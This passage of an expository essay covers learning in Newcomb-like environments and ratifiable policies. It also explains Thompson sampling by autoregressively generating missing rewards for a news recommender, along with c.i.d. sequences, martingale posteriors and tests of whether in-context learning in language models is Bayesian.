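Recurrence also becomes harder to justify, because it can depend on what the learner does. Suppose the learner is certain that an opponent will forgive one betrayal and refuse to deal after the second. If the only states are "dealing" and "refusing", histories with equal counts are equally probable once the actions are fixed. Yet no mixture of Markov decision processes can make this behavior certain, for the same reason that no mixture of chains makes A, A, B certain. Recording the number of betrayals in the state lets a Markov decision process represent this opponent, but then each betrayal leads to a state that the game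 never returns to, and a learner in a single game can't estimate how the opponent reacts there.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

The copying opponent responds to the learner's past moves, but other opponents, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, respond to what the learner is disposed to do. In this problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. The learner can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if they expected the learner to take that box alone.

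*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a bandit problem with smaller prizes. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not the outcomes of its random choices. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability $x$, that box contains 10 with probability $x$ and is otherwise empty. The transparent box always contains 5. On average, taking one box yields $10x$, taking both yields $10x+5$, and the policy yields $5+5x$.

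| Policy | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 10 | 7.50 |
| Always take one | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Under every policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is always to take one.

The theorems for actions don't apply to this problem because they need a single reward distribution for each list of actions. In the shortest possible list, a learner takes one box once. If the learner was certain to take one box, the reward is certain to be 10. If the learner decided by a coin toss that happened to select one box, the reward is 10 with probability only 1/2. The same list of actions has two reward distributions, so a belief can't yet satisfy or violate the condition that reordering actions together with their rewards leaves probabilities unchanged. A table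 of rewards by round and action doesn't fit this problem either.

The policy no longer cancels from Bayesian updating. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that a predictor or a fair coin toss determines whether the opaque box is filled. The learner takes one box and finds 10 inside. If the policy was always to take one box, this result was certain with a predictor and had probability 1/2 without one, so the probability of a predictor rises to 2/3. If the policy was to choose by tossing a fair coin, the result had probability 1/2 either way, and the probability of a predictor stays at 1/2. An onlooker would need to know the policy to learn from the record.

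Some predictors don't cause this difficulty. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. If the accuracy is 99 percent, taking one box is worth 9.90 and taking both is worth 5.10, whatever the learner's policy. An ordinary Markov decision process describes this version, and the theorems for actions can apply.

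The same distinction matters for a market that reacts to forecasts. If traders respond to each forecast after it is published, the forecast is an ordinary action that can have its own distribution of results. If traders know the forecaster's method and trade before publication, the result can depend on what the method was likely to announce, so the same forecast can have different results under different methods.

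### Which policies a learner can settle on

Many learning algorithms, such as average reinforcement learning, estimate what each action is worth and eventually choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues show that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might choose is at least as good as the alternatives, given that the learner follows that policy.

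In one version of Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes is ratifiable. Whatever the learner's current policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so a learner that follows its estimates keeps moving towards taking both. It ends up earning 5 per round when it could have earned 10. A learner that stops experimenting can keep taking one box, but only because its estimate for taking both is wrong or missing.

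Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as a failure. Defenders of taking both boxes say that the contents are already fixed, so leaving 5 behind gains nothing. Some also regard ratifiability as a requirement of rational choice. Their case is a serious one for a single choice by someone whose policy the predictor has already read. It is less persuasive as advice about which learning algorithm to use, because the predictor responds to the algorithm, and one that keeps taking a single box earns twice as much.

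Sometimes the best policy is ratifiable but some learners can't converge to it. In Death in Damascus, another philosophers' puzzle, Death goes to the city where he expects to find you, and you may stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In Bell and colleagues' version, avoiding him is worth 10. If you stay with probability $x$, the policy is worth $20x(1-x)$, which is highest at $x=1/2$. An algorithm that picks the best-looking action except for occasional random trials never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. A softmax learner, which makes better-looking actions more likely and gradually reduces its randomness, can do better. In simulations of a version where being caught in Aleppo is still worth 5, the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time, and the softmax learner reliably reached it if its randomness fell slowly enough.

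Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues prove that in one specially constructed problem, softmax learners almost surely never converge, although a ratifiable policy exists. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The learners that mostly picked the action that looked best kept switching between moves and repeated each one for longer and longer, much as in fictitious play of the Shapley game. Bell and colleagues believe that the frequencies of the moves don't converge here, but they haven't proved it.

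### Frequencies that belong to one policy

If frequencies do not converge, it is hard to interpret an unknown rate as a long-run frequency. Under exchangeability, probabilities can be both coherent predictions given what a learner knows and descriptions of frequencies that converge. *One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) separates these roles. Without exchangeability or a similar assumption, correct forecasts guarantee only that forecasting errors cancel out on average.

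Lu gives an example with two actions whose success rates never change. The learner revises its policy after each episode in response to the average reward, and eventually switches actions after every episode. Suppose the rates are 0.8 and 0.4 and each episode is ten times as long as the last. The overall average then swings between about 0.76 and 0.44 forever, although the success frequency of each action settles. This happens even if the learner knows both rates and forecasts every round correctly.

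If the policy and the environment both stay fixed and the process keeps returning to its states regularly, the average reward converges to a limit specific to that policy and environment. Lu points out that predicting another policy's average reward also requires a causal or structural model.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner who chooses by tossing a fair coin in every round will find that taking one box averages 5 and taking both averages 10. The rewards for each choice are exchangeable, and their averages are as stable as a slot machine's. But a learner who treats these averages as payout rates and always takes both boxes will get only 5 per round.

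Bell and colleagues think that self-driving cars face a mild form of this problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which. The experiment may show that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little time to journeys. If a company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, so journeys take longer and some of the safety gain disappears. Randomisation removes confounding from the daily choice, but the experiment doesn't measure how other drivers will respond to a different policy.

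A learner can try to restore the symmetry by treating whole policies as the arms. "Always take one box" and "toss a fair coin" then each have their own reward distribution. If the predictor responds only to the policy in use in that round, reordering policies together with their rewards changes nothing, and Piermont and Teper's theorem can apply to lists of policies. Bell and colleagues discuss earlier work showing that learners who assign values directly to policies usually find the best policy they consider.

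The drawback of this repair is that there are infinitely many policies, even with two actions. A learner can try only a few of them, so it has to assume that similar policies earn similar rewards. Bell and colleagues mostly make this continuity assumption, partly for mathematical convenience and partly because they think it is realistic.

Some environments respond to more than the learner's earlier moves. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the learner to test how it would behave in situations that never arise. One of them tests what the learner would do if every past reward had been zero. Two learners could then act identically in every round and still receive different rewards, because they would have acted differently after those hypothetical zero rewards.

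## A news recommender that predicts rewards without a parameter

Every morning, a news website publishes ten new articles. Each time a reader arrives, the site shows one headline and records whether the reader clicks. The articles are the arms and the clicks are the rewards. At first the site has no clicks on the new articles, but it has their headlines, along with the headlines and click records of thousands of older articles.

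A Bayesian gambler would give each article an unknown click rate, with a prior that depends on the headline. Training a neural network as a sequence model is easier than writing down such a prior for every headline. Theеnetwork uses the headline and the article's clicks so far to predict the probability that the next reader will click. It has many adjustable weights, but training fixes them before the day starts, and none of them represents the popularity of a particular article.

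In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong, Daniel Russo and Kelly Zhang show how to make decisions with such a model. They treat uncertainty as being about rewards that nobody has seen yet. If the site had the whole table of rewards, with a cell for every reader and article, it could look up which article gets the most clicks, but most of the cells are empty.

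### Filling in the empty cells

The site chooses a headline for each reader as follows:

1. Copy all the clicks and non-clicks seen so far into a fresh table.
2. Pick an article with an empty cell and ask the model for the probability of a click, given the headline and the article's record. Draw a result with that probability and write it in the cell.
3. Treat the drawn result as part of the article's record and repeat step 2 until the table is full.
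4. Show the article with the most clicks in the completed table.
5. Record what the reader does, throw away the imagined results and start again for the next reader.

The empty cells include those for earlier readers who saw a different headline. The site's choice of article only determines which article's record grows, so the choice itself doesn't count as evidence in the model.

Suppose the model's probabilities are correct given what the site knows. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive draws then gives the correct joint probability of the values in the empty cells, so the completed table has the same distribution as the real one, given the history. Each article is therefore as likely to be best in the completed table as in the real one, and choosing articles with these probabilities is Thompson sampling.

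This argument works for any correct joint distribution, exchangeable or not. Exchangeability connects it to the usual version of Thompson sampling, which draws a payout rate for each machine. If the model's predictions are those of an endless exchangeable sequence, the share of clicks converges to a limit as the imagined continuation grows, and the distribution of that limit is the posterior for the article's click rate. Imagining enough readers is then the same as drawing a click rate from the posterior. Exchangeability also means that the model needs only the article's own results, not where the readers who saw it came in the sequence.

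### Seven clicks in ten

Suppose an article has had 7 clicks from 10 readers, and the model has learned to predict by the rule of succession. It gives the next imagined reader a probability of 8/12 of clicking. If that reader clicks, the probability for the following one rises to 9/13, and otherwise it falls to 8/13. This works like drawing from a Pólya urn that starts with eight winning tickets and four losing ones.

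The share of clicks among the imagined readers converges to a different limit each time the site runs the procedure. These limits follow a Beta(8,4) distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. This is also the posterior that a gambler with a uniform prior would compute from the same ten readers. Its mean is 2/3, and its standard deviation is about 0.131. A moderately long continuation already comes close:

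| Imagined readers | Standard deviation of their share of clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.194 |
| 100 | 0.138 |
| 500 | 0.132 |
| No limit | 0.131 |

Suppose the site also has a second article with a known click rate of 70 percent. The first article's long-run click rate exceeds that in about 43 percent of continuations, so at this stage the site shows the first article to about 43 percent of readers. The proportion of readers who see it will change as real clicks arrive.

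Two shortcuts resemble this method but fail. In the first, the site imagines a single reader for each article and shows the article that gets a click, breaking ties with a coin toss. Suppose the site has learned from many thousands of readers that one article's click rate is 0.6 and another's is 0.7. It will still show the worse article 45 percent of the time, forever. In the second, the site imagines many readers but doesn't add their clicks to the record. If an article's next reader is predicted to click with probability 2/3, every imagined reader clicks with that same probability, so the average settles at 2/3. The site then never tries that article against one with a known rate of 0.7.

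The shortcuts fail because a prediction for one reader combines epistemic uncertainty about the article's popularity with aleatoric uncertainty about what that reader will do. The epistemic part shrinks as clicks arrive, but the aleatoric part remains even when the click rate is known. After 7 clicks in 10, the variance of the next result is 0.222, of which only 0.017 comes from uncertainty about the rate. The other 0.205 is aleatoric and averages out over a long continuation.

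Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, illustrate the difference with two coins. Coin A is fair, while coin B always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. Both have a 1/2 chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who wants as many heads as possible in ten tosses should nevertheless start with B, then keep it after heads and switch to A after tails. This gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from always tossing A. The difference shows up in imagined sequences of tosses, where A's share of heads is close to 1/2 and B's is always 0 or 1.

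### Experiments with simulated readers

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right prior. Each arm had two numerical features, and its payout rate came from one of two beta distributions that depended on them. They trained a neural network on 2,500 past arms, then applied it to new problems with ten arms, where it generated 500 imagined rewards per arm at each choice. Over 500 runs, the method's regret was close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior did worse, and an algorithm similar to UCB1 did worse still.

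The news experiment used headlines and click rates for about 11,000 articles from a Microsoft dataset, with 2,280 held back for testing. The model processed each headline with DistilBERT, a small language model. To speed up learning, the experiment transformed the recorded click rates to centre them around 0.5. It then simulated readers' responses with random draws based on each article's transformed rate. These draws guaranteed exchangeability, but the transformed rates were not those of the original site.

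The models that used headlines had the lowest regret, but they improved only modestly on Thompson sampling with a uniform prior. The uncertainty estimates were more impressive. Before any reader had responded to an article, the method's intervals for its average click rate contained the true value about as often as they should. An ensemble of 50 networks, a common way to measure a neural network's uncertainty, did very badly on this test. Cai and colleagues suggest that the ensemble measures uncertainty about the average article with a given headline, while the site needs an estimate of how far a particular article might differ from that average.

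Cai and colleagues also tested several decision rules with the same trained model in the artificial setting. Simulating one reward led to endless exploration, while averaging independently drawn rewards led to too little. In the news experiment, simulating longer continuations reduced regret, but the gain was negligible beyond a certain length. Even with a limit of 500 simulated rewards per article, choosing among ten articles requires about 5,000 predictions for each real reader. They expect this amount of computation to remain a problem and suggest training a faster network to imitate the method's choices.

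Another approach is to train a network to predict the best action instead of the rewards. With data on 2,500 past arms, this did about as well as generating rewards, but it did much worse with only 25, perhaps because knowing which arm was best reveals less than seeing each arm's rewards.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extended the method to readers with known characteristics. The site also simulates future readers, uses the completed table to fit a rule for matching readers to articles, and applies that rule to the reader who has just arrived. In artificial and news-based tests, each averaged over 500 problems with ten actions and 500 rounds, this method had lower regret than five alternatives that used either the same model or a linear one. The designer can also require the fitted rule to be fair or to stay within a budget.

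### From prediction errors to lost clicks

A trained model is never perfect, so it matters how much its errors cost. Write $A$ for the number of articles and $T$ for the number of readers. Cai and colleagues prove that the average regret per reader is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{A\log A}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac A2\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

Here $\ell(\hat p)$ is the model's expected prediction loss over one article's full record, where each result adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A perfect model has loss $\ell(p^*)$. The regret compares the site's choices with showing everyone the article that turns out to be best.

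The first term is the loss from exploring with a perfect model. With ten articles, it is about 0.15 clicks per reader for 500 readers and 0.015 for 50,000. The second term is the loss from the model's imperfection. The proof assumes that the articles' records are independent and that the real clicks on each article are exchangeable, but the model doesn't have to be exchangeable. The order in which the site collects clicks depends on its own choices, but this order doesn't matter because the real clicks are exchangeable. It is therefore enough to train the model to predict complete past records from first reader to last.

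The second term is small only if the model's loss is very close to the minimum. With ten articles, a loss just 0.01 above the minimum over an article's whole record already makes this term about 0.22 clicks per reader. The bound thus shows that better prediction leads to better guarantees, but it gives little indication of how well an ordinary trained model will do, for which the experiments are better evidence.

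The second term also doesn't shrink as readers arrive, and Cai and colleagues show that this is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose one arm gives a reward half the time, and another is equally likely to have a reward rate of 3/4 or 1/4. A recommender whose model assigns the rate of 3/4 a probability of only $1/T^2$ will almost certainly never try the second arm or see the results that would correct the model.

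The same tendency to ignore unpromising arms helps when the model is right. Suppose the site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 readers. The general bound for a perfect model is about 0.59 clicks per reader. If, given the headlines, only 20 articles on average have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the best, a refined bound gives 0.18.

For readers with known characteristics, Zhang and colleagues replace $\log A$ in the first term with the entropy of the fitted rule's choices. This entropy measures the site's uncertainty about which article the rule would choose for each reader, and it is lower when the headlines make some choices very unlikely. The second term is $\sqrt{2(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*))}$, where the loss now covers all the articles together.

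### Starting from predictions

The recommender follows an approach that goes back to de Finetti and that Fortini and Petrone call predictive modelling. The statistician writes down a predictive probability for every possible record, without first choosing a family of distributions and a prior. These probabilities determine a unique joint distribution.

The joint distribution is exchangeable if and only if the predictions meet two conditions. First, reordering the past results must not change the next prediction. Second, after any record of past results, the probability that the next two results are one value and then another must be the same as the probability of those two values in the reverse order.

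Suppose a model gives the first reader a 0.5 chance of clicking, and gives the second reader a 0.7 chance if the first clicked and a 0.4 chance otherwise. These predictions meet the first condition, because a single past result can't be reordered. But they fail the second, because the probability of a click followed by no click is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the probability of no click followed by a click is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

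Fortini and Petrone acknowledge that it isn't easy to design predictions that meet both conditions. Someone who starts from predictions has to check for exchangeability, which would follow automatically from starting with a prior.

### Conditionally identically distributed sequences

There is a weaker condition that still provides a long-run frequency. A sequence is conditionally identically distributed, or c.i.d., if after any record the next observation and every later one have the same distribution:

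$$P(X_{n+1}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(X_{n+k}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but the model with predictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 is not c.i.d. Before anyone has responded, it gives the first reader a 0.5 chance of clicking and the second a chance of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, although it has no information that distinguishes them.

A c.i.d. sequence need not be exchangeable. For example, a forecaster could start at 0.5 and, after each reader, keep 90 percent of the old prediction and add 0.1 if the reader clicked. If the current prediction is $p$, the next one will on average be $0.9p+0.1p=p$, so the sequence is c.i.d. But order matters, as it does when a learner updates propensities this way. The forecaster predicts a click with probability 0.55 after seven clicks and then three misses, but 0.70 after three misses and then seven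 clicks.

The predictions of a c.i.d. sequence form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between fixed limits converges with probability one. A learner with c.i.d. predictions can therefore generate a long continuation, note where the predictions settle, and repeat this many times. The values where they settle form a distribution called a martingale posterior, an idea developed by Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker. As Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, it can serve the same purpose in prediction as an ordinary posterior. The two agree if the predictions come from a Bayesian model.

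For the rule of succession after 7 clicks in 10, the martingale posterior is Beta(8,4). The predictions of the forecaster who always moves by a tenth can settle only at 0 or 1, because anywhere else each new result would keep moving them. If this forecaster's current prediction is also 2/3, the martingale posterior gives probability 2/3 to an article that eventually every reader clicks and 1/3 to one that eventually no reader does. Two forecasters can agree about the next reader but have very different beliefs about the long run, because those beliefs depend on how strongly predictions respond to new data. A sensible rule needs adjustments that shrink as the record grows, as they do in the rule of succession.

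A learner who gives up exchangeability can no longer summarize an article's history by counts alone, since two articles with 7 clicks in 10 can get different predictions. The whole sequence also needn't be a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. A c.i.d. sequence is only asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that later observations behave more and more like an exchangeable sequence. With several articles, reordering the choices together with their clicks can change the probabilities, so Piermont and Teper's theorem no longer justifies a click rate for each article.

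In return, the learner can use simpler algorithms. Fortini and Petrone show that some algorithms that update a prediction after each observation amount to Bayesian learning with asymptotic exchangeability. One example is online gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each error. This result provides a measure of uncertainty for methods that otherwise give only a single prediction. The trade seems reasonable when data are plentiful and order matters little, but poor for a site that must judge an article after ten readers.

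### Tests of language models

A general language model can also predict the next result from earlier ones in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and many researchers had suggested that it approximates Bayesian inference. In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested this by checking whether models' predictions were c.i.d.

They motivate the test with a drug trial of 100 patients, 50 of whom have already been treated. The trial's design makes the order of patients irrelevant. A company could ask a model directly about one of the remaining patients, or it could first have the model invent results for the others and add them to the prompt. Averaged over many invented sets, the second answer should equal the first, because the invented results provide no new information.

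Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions stayed stable over short continuations but drifted over longer ones in some settings. The researchers call this drift an "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change on average when it is given data it generated itself. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

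The drift would matter for a recommender because it relies on long continuations. If the click probability tends to rise as the model processes its own output, the imagined averages will be too high. But the tested models are several generations old, so we can't infer from these results how current ones behave. The tested models were also trained mostly on ordinary text, where order usually matters, and not on thousands of click records.

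Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model is exchangeable either. The forecaster who always moves by a tenth would pass, since the test checks only that predictions don't drift on average. Testing exchangeability also requires comparing the probabilities of the same results in different orders.

### Building the symmetry in or learning it from data

The surest way to get exchangeable predictions is to put the parameter back into the model. In one of Cai and colleagues' models, a network takes the headline as input and outputs the two constants of a beta prior for the article. The predictions are exactly exchangeable because they follow from this prior and the clicks so far.

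This model learns only from the number of clicks, and a beta distribution can't represent every prior. In the artificial experiment, the true prior often had two peaks, one for unpopular arms and one for popular ones. Models with beta priors gave noticeably worse intervals there than the more flexible network. By de Finetti's theorem, any model that is exchangeable for sequences of every length has some mixing measure, so a designer who builds in the full symmetry also chooses which priors the model can represent.

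Others have tried to build the symmetry into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer is normally given each item's position. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) describes a version without this information, in which each prediction depends on the earlier observations but not on their order. The paper compares this design with shuffling the training data and with adding a penalty during training. It considers these methods because an unconstrained model gives no guarantee for sequences longer than those it was trained on.

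Mittal and colleagues prove that several recent designs of this kind don't guarantee exchangeability. The designs make predictions independent of the order of past results, but don't make the sequence c.i.d. A model with such a design could still give the first reader a 0.5 chance of clicking and the second 0.55. In experiments with artificial data, the designs also needed more computation and did worse than a standard transformer, which reads observations in order.

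If the real clicks are exchangeable, making a model exchangeable need not harm its predictions. A designer can take any model's probability for a sequence and average it over all possible orders. The averaged model is exchangeable, at least for sequences of that length, and its expected loss is never higher than the original's. In the small example, averaging gives each of the two mixed results a probability of 0.175. The special transformers therefore probably perform poorly because of how they restrict the network's calculations. Averaging over every order of 500 clicks is usually impractical, though.

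Learning the symmetry from data takes less computation but is only approximate. Cai and colleagues also train on artificial records made by repeatedly sampling at random from an article's real results. Zhang and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the reader-click pairs. Neither method guarantees exchangeable predictions, but if the real clicks are exchangeable, any remaining asymmetry adds to the prediction loss. A site can therefore compare models by their loss on held-out articles, without a separate test of symmetry.

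Learning the symmetry seems better when the site has many complete past records. With few records, a built-in beta prior is safer, because the model doesn't have to learn from scratch how quickly to change its predictions. Many sites have only partial records, and earlier recommendation rules may also have confounded them. Neither approach corrects for this.

Real clicks may also not be exchangeable, since news gets old and morning readers can differ from evening ones. Building symmetry into the model or shuffling its training records would prevent it from learning these patterns. A model trained on records in their original order could learn that interest fades, and the procedure for completing the table would still work if it also tracked when each reader arrived. The site might then do better to choose the article that looks best for the current reader, because the article with the most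 clicks over the whole day may be out of date.
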